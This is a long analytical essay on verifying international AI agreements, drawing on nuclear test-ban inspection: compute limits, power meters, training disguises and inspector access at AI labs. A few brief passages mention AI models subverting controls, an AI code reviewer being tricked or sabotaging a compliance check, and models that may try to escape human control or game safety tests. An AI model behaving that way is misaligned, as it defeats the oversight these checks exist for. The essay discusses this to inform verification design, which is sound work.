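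The inspectors were at fault in the main access dispute that Alaa Eldin and colleagues describe, because one of them took a sample before asking the host's permission. The host could have asked for that inspector to leave, and a host that wanted to obstruct a real inspection would welcome such a mistake. The team also needed permission from landowners and local people to install equipment, which caused delays even though Jordan was a willing host.

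Other delays had nothing to do with the host. The inspectors underestimated travel times, and they lost some data when rodents chewed through cables. Experts who watched the exercise thought that more sampling might have led the team to a planted iodine-131 sample earlier. Because iodine-131 decays quickly, losing a week to bad planning sets a team back almost as much as losing a week to the host denying access.

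Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the exercise had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion (IPS, *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014). His claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the organisers had planted clues for the inspectors to find, whereas a real violator would try to remove them. Walker, who had moved from playing the host to leading the evaluation, was more careful. He told IPS that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and had improved on the one in Kazakhstan.

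The next exercise went ahead 12 years later, in October 2026. Sri Lanka had agreed to host but withdrew, and Namibia replaced it. Hartman reported that by the middle of the month, inspectors were searching for sites that the organisers had planted. A full evaluation will probably take many months, since the CTBTO and its members planned to spend a year studying the lessons from Jordan.

The Namibian scenario used invented data, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). But the search area included the Rössing uranium mine, so the inspectors had to work around a real industrial site. The evaluation will be most useful for judging managed access if it records how long each access dispute lasted and what evidence the team lost during it.

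*The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) acknowledges that exercises are unavoidably somewhat artificial. For example, organisers can choose the location in advance, while a real inspection team has to go wherever the event happened. Alaa Eldin and colleagues suggest holding a double exercise at the Russian and American test sites, Novaya Zemlya and Nevada. Both governments would have real secrets to protect there, so their negotiators would have to decide what they were willing to let foreign inspectors measure.

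## What inspectors of an AI facility would measure and what the operator would protect

No agreement between states appears to give foreign inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre, so governments have not yet had to negotiate what such inspectors could measure. But several American AI companies have voluntarily let in outside evaluators. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

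An operator's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also counts algorithms, training data and users' data as highly sensitive. Anthropic says that information about compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, can be commercially sensitive too. This creates a difficulty for inspectors, because an agreement might limit compute and they would then need to measure it.

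### What outside evaluators see today

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

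A METR report from November shows how much redaction can remove. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and reviewing internal data, including training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

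OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, published the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so they can be compared with managed access.

| Question | Test-ban treaty | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The Director-General, in the inspection mandate | The two sides agree on it, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
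| Who picks the inspectors? | The Director-General, from a list that states can object to in advance | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve them |
| What does a refusal oblige the operator to do? | Make every reasonable effort to offer an alternative | The published terms mention no such duty |
| Where can inspectors take a dispute? | Their report, which goes to every member state | OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
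| What can the operator keep out of the report? | Irrelevant secrets, if the Director-General agrees | It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Do outsiders learn about refusals? | Yes, the report describes the access granted | Yes, Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious gap in an agreement between states, because a rule on training applies to a model while it is still internal. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but only the board's safety committee will receive the complete findings.

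Apollo Research, another of the four groups, is to keep six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

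Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and concludes that the programme falls short of the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised in September. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistakes. But if an employee revealed a secret training run, Apollo would have to find other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm the accusation before publishing it.

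By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about what they had agreed. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Under a treaty, someone other than the operator would have to interpret the mandate, because otherwise the operator could narrow any inspection after approving it.

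Some voluntary terms suit research better than enforcement. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but it would also give an operator that had broken an agreement time to hide the violation.

The evaluators at Anthropic see a great deal and publish only part of it, whereas a spectrometer with a filter keeps inspectors from seeing most of the data. If an American evaluator leaks something, an American company can rely on contracts and American courts, but these would be little help against an inspector who had gone home to a rival state.

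Even loyal evaluators can lose data. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near-misses. Keeping inspectors out would not make the secrets safe either. EconoTimes carried a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems are highly vulnerable to state hackers.

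### Six ways to check an agreement between states

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, studied how rival states could check each other's AI work without stealing its secrets. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. Their proposals apply to projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for months, and inspectors would have to establish four things:

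1. The operator's declared models and their outputs came from the work it describes.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed requirements.
3. The operator has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

A careful cheat will choose the route with the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat would build a hidden data centre and face a 20 per cent chance of detection.

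Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle cover all four points. One uses security features inside the chips. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved software, and "Confidential Computing" protects data while the chip processes it. Chips with these features could keep trustworthy logs for a confidential analysis. This method would give inspectors the most detail, but they would have to trust the chips, and a state might suspect that a rival's supplier had built in a back door. The parties might also have to replace older chips that are not secure enough.

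Another method is to put taps on the cables between chips. Training a large model takes many chips, which constantly exchange data, so a tap can record much of what they are doing. Both sides would examine the taps beforehand, and a computer that both trusted would compare the recorded traffic with the declared work. The computer could report only whether they matched. The taps could fit existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips. When Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, nobody had worked out how to analyze the recorded traffic this way.

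Power meters and similar sensors would reveal much less. Inspectors would use their readings to estimate the total work the chips did and check whether the declared work adds up to it. The sensors cannot read the weights or the data, but inspectors would need another way to check the declarations themselves.

The last three methods are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which all rely on people. States have used all three before and could start them with little preparation. Whistleblowers would report to the inspectors in private and only on a narrow range of subjects, which limits what else they reveal. How well these methods work depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal they are. A secret project with 500 staff is more likely to be exposed than one with 20, but an authoritarian government can make it very dangerous for the staff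 of either to talk to inspectors.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The trouble with restricted detectors in Kazakhstan showed how far a plausible design can be from a tested one.

### How to check a training run by repeating parts of it

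Sensors have to work together with a check on the declarations. One candidate is to repeat small parts of the declared training, which could work as follows:

1. During training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a hash of each copy. The operator keeps the copies, along with the data and code used in each interval.
2. Afterwards, the inspectors choose some intervals at random.
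3. A computer that both sides guard loads the weights from the start of an interval and runs the declared code on the declared data.
4. It compares the result with the weights saved at the end of the interval and tells the inspectors only whether they match.

The hashes prevent the operator from inventing a new history once it knows which intervals the inspectors have chosen. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false interval is

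P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent are false, checking 60 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. If only 1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 45 per cent. Random checks are therefore good at catching large violations but not small ones, which is one reason Baker and colleagues concentrate on large projects.

The checks need a lot of computing power. A 289-day training run on 10,000 chips contains about 6,900 one-hour intervals. Repeating 60 of them would take a guarded cluster of 500 similar chips about 50 days, even if it worked as efficiently as the original. Shorter intervals would speed up the checks, but the operator would have to store more copies of the weights.

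An honest operator might also fail the check. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so two runs of the same program can give different results. The inspectors would have to require software that always performs operations in the same order or allow some difference between runs, though allowing a larger difference would make cheating easier to hide.

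A cheat could also declare a program that performs its stated task but also does hidden work. The guarded computer would repeat both and report a match. Baker and colleagues therefore list tests for deceptive code and data among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### A relevance list for one rule

The test-ban experts could agree on 17 particulate isotopes because they knew what inspectors were looking for. For AI, the list of what inspectors may learn depends on the rule they are checking. Suppose states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train a model without telling the other parties. The table puts the possible measurements roughly in order of how much they reveal.

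| Measurement | What it helps to prove | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Number, type and serial numbers of chips | The most work the site could do, and that the operator has not shown the same chips at two sites | The size of the operator's investment |
| Power use and running hours | When the chips were busy, and roughly how busy | The timing of projects, and how efficiently the operator uses its chips |
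| Amount of traffic between chips | Whether many chips were working on one task | Hints about the model's size and design |
| Workload logs | Which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long | Research plans, customers and project names |
| Content of the traffic | Whether the chips did the declared work | Potentially code, data and weights |
| Saved weights, with the training data and code | Whether the declared training run really happened | The model itself and the method for making it |

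For this rule, the inspectors could reasonably see the number and type of chips and their running hours. A trusted computer could use the logs, traffic and weights to calculate how much compute each training run used. It would report to the inspectors only whether each run was above or below 10²⁶ operations, which would keep the exact figure private. The agreement should fix the threshold, because inspectors who could choose a new one every week could work out the exact figure in a few steps.

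The inspectors do not need to know what the model can do, what data it was trained on or who uses it. An operator could withhold all of this from them without weakening the check, as long as the trusted computer had what it needed.

Chip counts are sensitive because a rival that knows how many chips a company has, and of what type, can estimate how soon the company could train its next model. But every other check depends on the chip count, so an operator that will not reveal it cannot meaningfully take part.

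### 10,000 chips and 10²⁶ operations

Chip numbers and running hours can sometimes show that an operator has kept to the limit. The time needed to reach it is

T = C / (N × r × u)

Here C is the limit, N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and u is its utilisation, the share of that maximum it achieves in practice. With 10,000 chips, 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation,

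T = 10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 289 days.

The length of the run depends heavily on utilisation, which is hard to measure from outside. At 30 per cent the run would take 386 days, and at 50 per cent it would take 231. Even at 100 per cent, the maximum possible, the chips would need 116 days. If the site has been running for only 100 days, it cannot have broken the limit on its own, and inspectors can establish this without learning anything about the operator's models.

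Even this bound depends on how an operation is defined. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the figure of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit numbers and the operator trains with 8-bit ones, the minimum falls to 58 days. The inspectors should calculate the minimum using the chip's speed in its fastest format, unless the agreement specifies another.

The bound is much less useful for the largest sites. Baker and colleagues noted that frontier development was already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. With 100,000 of the chips in this example, an operator could reach the limit in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or in less than 12 days at full utilisation. Almost every site of that size would have had time to break the rule, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

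An operator could also divide a run between sites. One site with 5,000 chips would take 579 days to finish the run alone, but two such sites could finish it together in 289 days if the connection between them were fast enough. Inspectors who visited only one site might wrongly conclude that the operator was far below the limit. They need a count of all the operator's chips, including any it has rented or hidden.

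Power measurements can narrow the range a little. If each chip draws 700 watts at full load, 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts, and a reading far below that for several months would show that many were idle. A high reading is harder to interpret, because a chip can use a lot of power while doing its work inefficiently. Baker and colleagues list modelling the relationship between a chip's power use and the work it does as an open problem.

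### Training or serving users

The same chips can train a model or answer users' questions. Suppose the 10,000 chips have run for 300 days at 40 per cent utilisation, doing 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. The operator says it used a third of these to serve users and the rest for one training run. That run would have used 0.69 × 10²⁶ operations, well below the limit. If the operator is lying and used them all for the training run, it has broken the rule. The chip count and running hours are the same in both cases.

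The traffic between chips may help inspectors tell training from serving users. In conventional training, thousands of chips regularly stop to combine their results, so their traffic and power use rise and fall together. Serving usually involves smaller groups of chips, and demand tends to fall when users are asleep. But an operator could smooth out these patterns or imitate them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, is even harder to tell from serving, because the model has to produce a huge number of answers to learn from, and the chips doing this behave much as they do when they serve users.

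To prove that it served users, the operator could store their requests and the model's answers. The trusted computer would pick some at random and check that the declared model gives the same answers. Baker and colleagues suggest extending the checks on training in this way. But the operator would have to keep private conversations that it might otherwise have deleted. It would also have to show that the requests came from real users, since it could easily generate millions of fake ones.

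The inspectors' estimate of the total work would still be uncertain. If it were accurate to within 5 per cent, about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in the example could go undetected. That is too little to break this rule by itself, but it is roughly 16 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A rule with a much lower limit would need more accurate sensors or more intrusive checks.

### Other rules need other lists

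The measurements on this list would do little to verify a pause in training. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A rival trying to confirm the delay would learn almost nothing from Anthropic's chip count, because the chips would presumably still be in use for serving users and running experiments. The rival would need to know what kind of work the chips were doing, which Anthropic has more reason to hide than the number of chips.

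If a rule required companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, inspectors would need to know that the model in use was the one that had passed, not how long the chips had run. A hash of the weights could show this without revealing them. However, companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the weights and therefore the hash. The trusted computer would then have to repeat the compression or test the released version again.

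Inspectors could not rely on testing the public version of a model from outside. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and send them to a safer model, and that outside tests would miss models the operator uses only internally.

Nobody can yet write a relevance list for some of the rules that governments may want most. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests that exist. An inspector can check whether a training run used more than 10²⁶ operations, but if a rule requires only that a model be safe, almost anything in the building could be relevant, and the operator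 and the inspectors would have to argue about each item separately.

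## Which parts of the test-ban model carry over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Many of them discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is one of the most detailed arguments for drawing such lessons. Baker expresses "qualified optimism" that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying limits on large-scale training would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame. His main evidence is that the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failure. For test bans, that record covers the monitoring stations but not managed access, because no test-ban inspection has taken place.

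Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the comparison with nuclear governance because the technologies are so different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it needs no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium, and its strategic value grows gradually instead of arriving with the first bomb. These are good objections to an agency that tries to stop AI from spreading, but they are less relevant to whether an instrument can check one building without exposing its secrets. Inspectors would still need to know which buildings to check.

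The argument for copying the test-ban arrangement has six premises:

1. States can list in advance what inspectors may learn.
2. A violation produces a signal that an instrument can separate from secrets.
3. The evidence lasts, and some of it spreads beyond the places the host closes.
4. The host cannot cheaply fake or disguise the signal.
5. A neutral body can keep, certify and test the instruments.
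6. Rules for a search after one event also suit a facility in constant use.

### A data centre with one closed hall

To test these premises, suppose the rule again forbids training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without telling the other parties. Inspectors visit a data centre with four halls, each containing 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. The operator shows them three halls but closes the fourth, saying that it runs weather forecasts for the air force and has nothing to do with the agreement. The hall has been running for 300 days, which at 40 per cent utilisation is just long enough to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

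A state hosting a test-ban inspection can make a similar claim. Under the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), it may use the arrival briefing to point out places it considers unrelated to the inspection, but the inspectors do not have to believe it.

### Who would revise the list

An explosion next year would produce the same fission products as one in 1996, so a list of relevant radionuclides does not go out of date. But the experts took years to agree on what should be on the list, because physics did not settle it. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* similarly argues that states had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. AI's lack of a ready-made list is therefore not a decisive objection to using the test-ban model.

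The pace of change is a bigger problem. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, defends monitoring training compute for now, but not permanently. One reason is that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run, by reasoning for longer when people use it. Better training methods would also weaken a limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, after three years a run just under a limit of 10²⁶ operations could produce a model that would originally have needed almost 8 × 10²⁶.

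States would therefore have to revise both the limit and the list of permitted measurements. According to Baker's history of the IAEA, some changes, such as new technology for inspections, needed only a majority vote. Others needed ratification by national legislatures, and these took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. To make revision easier, an AI agreement could put the limit and the list in an annex and have technical experts review them every six months. The main text could permanently forbid inspectors from taking certain things, such as model weights.

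Treaty members can settle the test-ban equipment list by a two-thirds vote, but this would not work for an agreement between only the United States and China, since each would have a veto. The existing list should therefore stay in force until both accept a new one, so that neither could end inspections by refusing to negotiate.

The list would settle part of the dispute over the closed hall. If it includes the number and type of chips in every hall, the operator cannot withhold that information by calling the hall unrelated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues object that AI chips are harder to judge than a chemical weapon such as sarin, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This difference looks smaller when the comparison is with test-ban evidence, because reactors as well as nuclear explosions produce barium-140, and inspectors have to work out its source. But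 the objection is still strong against a rule about dangerous abilities, because chip counts and power readings cannot show what a model can do.

### What a power meter reveals

A power meter, like a restricted spectrometer, might give inspectors the information they need without revealing secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models new to it.

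The probe took 10 million readings per second, which could reveal much more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements to recover networks' designs and weights and to reconstruct users' text. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier attacks that power traces carry information about the model and its inputs. A fast probe near the chips is therefore as worrying for an operator as an unrestricted germanium detector is for a weapons plant.

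A much slower meter may be enough. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that needs only two power readings per second. A training run's power use rises and falls about once a second, and the method follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data centres, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of inference cases.

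We can put an upper limit on what such a meter could leak. If each reading takes 16 bits, 300 days of readings come to

2 × 16 × 300 × 86,400 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁸ bits

or about 104 megabytes. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, about 19,000 times as much. The record could not contain the model, however clever future analysts became. Like Soreq's energy windows, the slow meter protects most of the secret by never recording it.

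But the useful signal also reveals details of the training run. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the speed of the rhythm depends on the model's size, the amount of data in each training step and the arrangement of the hardware. Daley warns that "the signal and the secret travel together" and that a rival could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, hiring data and supply-chain information. He wants instruments to have what he calls filterability, which means the inspected side can verify what they collected, kept and disclosed. He says it is still conjecture whether this is possible against a hostile state.

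For the closed hall, a sealed box could check for a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched. It would report only whether it found one, so inspectors would not learn the exact speed. The box could keep an encrypted copy of the readings in case of a dispute, with the key split between the two sides.

Filtering code is harder than filtering power readings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only what bears on compliance, much as Osiris does with a spectrum. The paper acknowledges that someone could trick the AI reviewer, or that the reviewer might itself try to sabotage the check. Unlike a soil sample, code can contain text written to mislead the software that analyzes it, so inspectors who tested the reviewer only on honest code would learn very little about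 how it performs against a cheat.

### Evidence that someone has to record

The test-ban model fails for AI computations unless monitoring begins before the violation. A nuclear explosion leaves debris, gas and aftershocks that inspectors can look for even if no one set up instruments beforehand. A computation gives off heat, but once the operator deletes the files, there may be nothing left in the data hall to measure. Inspectors who arrived months later would find only the chips and whatever records the operator had chosen to keep. An electricity bill might show that the chips had been in use, but not what they had computed.

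Several proposals aim to create the missing evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world to gather raw evidence of how its chips are used. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes captured evidence that could identify every forward pass (a single run of data through a model), along with the hardware it ran on and the time. Unlike barium-140, these records would not lose their value as evidence over time, but the operator would have to worry about them for as long as they existed.

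Test-ban inspectors may work right up to the boundary of a restricted-access site. Similarly, inspectors of a data centre could put a meter on the cable that supplies a closed hall, but it would have to be there from the beginning. The meter should be on that hall's own cable because Kimpson and colleagues' results do not show that a meter on the site's main supply would detect a training run in the hall. They assumed that the main training run accounted for 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power, whereas one hall of four would account for only about a quarter.

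The treaty's cap on closed land would have to work differently for AI. For a data centre, the important limit is not distance but how much computing the operator can do out of sight. The largest number of chips that cannot reach the limit within a year, even at full utilisation, is

N = 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3,170

If the state could close no more than 3,170 such chips to inspectors in total, the inspectors would not need to know what those chips did that year. The air force's hall holds about three times that many, so the state could not close all of it.

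The cap on how many chips an operator may close to inspectors should be a fixed number, like the treaty's 50 square kilometres, rather than a percentage. Five per cent of a million chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 23 days at full utilisation. The allowance also cannot simply reset each year, because a cheat could save a half-trained model and continue training it the next year. To prevent this, both sides could supervise the wiping of all memory in the closed hall, a defence that *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also includes.

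### What it costs to disguise training

The operator of an AI facility can rewrite its training program, whereas a country under test-ban inspection cannot change the energy of barium-140's gamma rays. The operator can also control the software that reads the sensors built into its chips. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator could replay readings from permitted work while the chips did something else, so they recommend that inspectors use their own probe.

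Researchers tested four ways of disguising AI training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A detector trained on the other three disguises caught the hardest one between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule aimed at that disguise raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent. This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, and a real operator would try a new one.

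Kimpson and colleagues tested eight strategies for hiding training. The best could hide it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way were still detectable over a whole day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267 per cent more compute. If the same were true in the closed hall, a run that normally took 289 days would take between 558 and 1,061 days. That delay would be a serious drawback for an operator in a hurry, but a government that wanted the model badly enough might accept it.

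These figures support the premise that disguises are costly, but the evidence is weaker than it is for spectrometers, because Kimpson and colleagues had no power readings from a real data centre, while Osiris measured real sources in the field.

False alarms would also add up. If inspectors applied the one-day test to 100 honest halls every day, they would expect about 36 false alarms a year. The air force's hall could cause many more, because other work with a regular cycle can produce meter readings that look like training. A weather simulation runs in short time steps, and its chips exchange results between steps, so it may have a similar rhythm and could set off the alarm every day even if the operator is telling the truth.

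Here an AI agreement most needs the treaty's duty to offer alternative means. The operator could save the inputs and results of its forecasts, and a guarded computer could rerun the forecasts from randomly chosen hours, just as it would repeat parts of a declared training run. An operator that had secretly trained a model during those hours would have no forecasts from them unless it had made them on other chips, so inspectors would also need to know how many chips it had elsewhere. If the air force refused even this check, it could reduce the hall to 3,170 chips and keep its forecasts secret.

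### Who would keep the meters

Daley proposes that the United States and China jointly govern a body like the Technical Secretariat. It would receive narrowly specified records and request managed access if those records showed signs of a violation.

Treaties between two states offer less precedent for a neutral inspection body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time. National inspectors are not necessarily weaker. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements for the strength of their verification, and two American treaties with Moscow, START I and New START, ranked highest with 59 and 57 out of 100. The ranking depends partly on the researchers'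 choice of weights, but it suggests that neutrality matters less when both sides can demand equally good access.

A meter is also much easier to certify than a modern AI chip, so it would help if a design did not depend on processors that both sides trust. An AI agreement should go further than the test-ban rules and let the operator take apart a few meters, chosen at random from a batch, before the inspectors install the others. The operator could then see that the meters had no radio and could not take more than two readings per second.

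The approved equipment list could therefore start with a single meter. That would be a modest start, but Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Starting small would also avoid a delay like that of the test-ban experts, who took 23 years to complete the first comprehensive draft of their list.

Hiring the staff may be harder than building the meters. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A technician could install a meter, but the secretariat would need highly paid experts to judge whether a new training method could make it give false readings.

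The experts would also need shared test data, like the American laboratories' spectra of compliant and non-compliant scenarios. Gargiulo and Kulp have made a start by publishing all their recordings, including 680 of disguised training. But the recordings come from a single chip, so they cannot show how 10,000 chips behave together. A better collection would include recordings of whole halls running real weather simulations, ordinary training and disguised training. Testers should not know in advance which workload each recording contains.

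Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as an encouraging precedent. It spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the test-ban treaty's verification system, so scientists from rival states can evidently work on such problems before their governments agree on a treaty. AI would need much shorter test cycles, and Daley wants the tests to have agreed threat models, disclosed funding and independent replication. He would share the most sensitive evasion methods only with a panel that both sides trust, so that potential cheats could not learn them from the tests.

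### When there is no explosion to investigate

A test-ban inspection is triggered by an event at a particular time and place and ends within 130 days, whereas a data centre runs all year and a violation there may look like normal operation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspections are possible now but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

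The test-ban timetable would also be too slow for the largest sites, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Nearly everything of interest in a data centre is inside a building, and under the test ban inspectors may have to wait 25 days to enter one. By then, a training run could be almost over. Daley observes that detecting a run after someone has copied the finished model provides information but not a warning.

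Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with inspections as a backup. This resembles the test-ban treaty as a whole more than its inspection rules, since the CTBTO's stations already run continuously. The group would also let some anomalies trigger an inspection automatically, because governments hesitate to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. With so many false alarms possible, it would be better if an alarm triggered a request for an explanation and inspectors entered only if simpler checks failed.

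The treaty's staged approach could still be useful if the stages were much shorter. One possible version for the closed hall is below.

| Step | Deadline after the alarm | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| The meter reports a training-like rhythm | At once | Only that the rhythm is present |
| The operator explains it | 2 days | The kind of work it says the hall does |
| A guarded computer reruns some forecasts | 7 days | Whether the results match |
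| Two inspectors enter the hall | 10 days | How many chips it has and how they connect |

Other treaties offer better precedents for constant oversight than the test ban does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Baker notes that such monitors could not enter the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes similar joint monitoring at data centre gates, mainly to keep track of chips. Inspectors could then confirm, without going inside, that the closed hall had not grown.

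AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states could do without most of these restrictions. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and read their messages, work logs and code. This would need no new technology, and inspectors could check compliance with research rules, which a power meter could not do. The article argues that companies would lose little, because states can already steal their secrets. But Chatham House says China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. Wan and colleagues also think such deep access would be harder to justify for AI than for weapons.

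AI Frontiers cites a precedent in which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand. Baker notes, however, that under New START a soft cover hid the warheads' technical details while inspectors counted the objects underneath. Inspectors in the air force's hall could likewise count the chips and trace the cables with the screens off and the labels covered.
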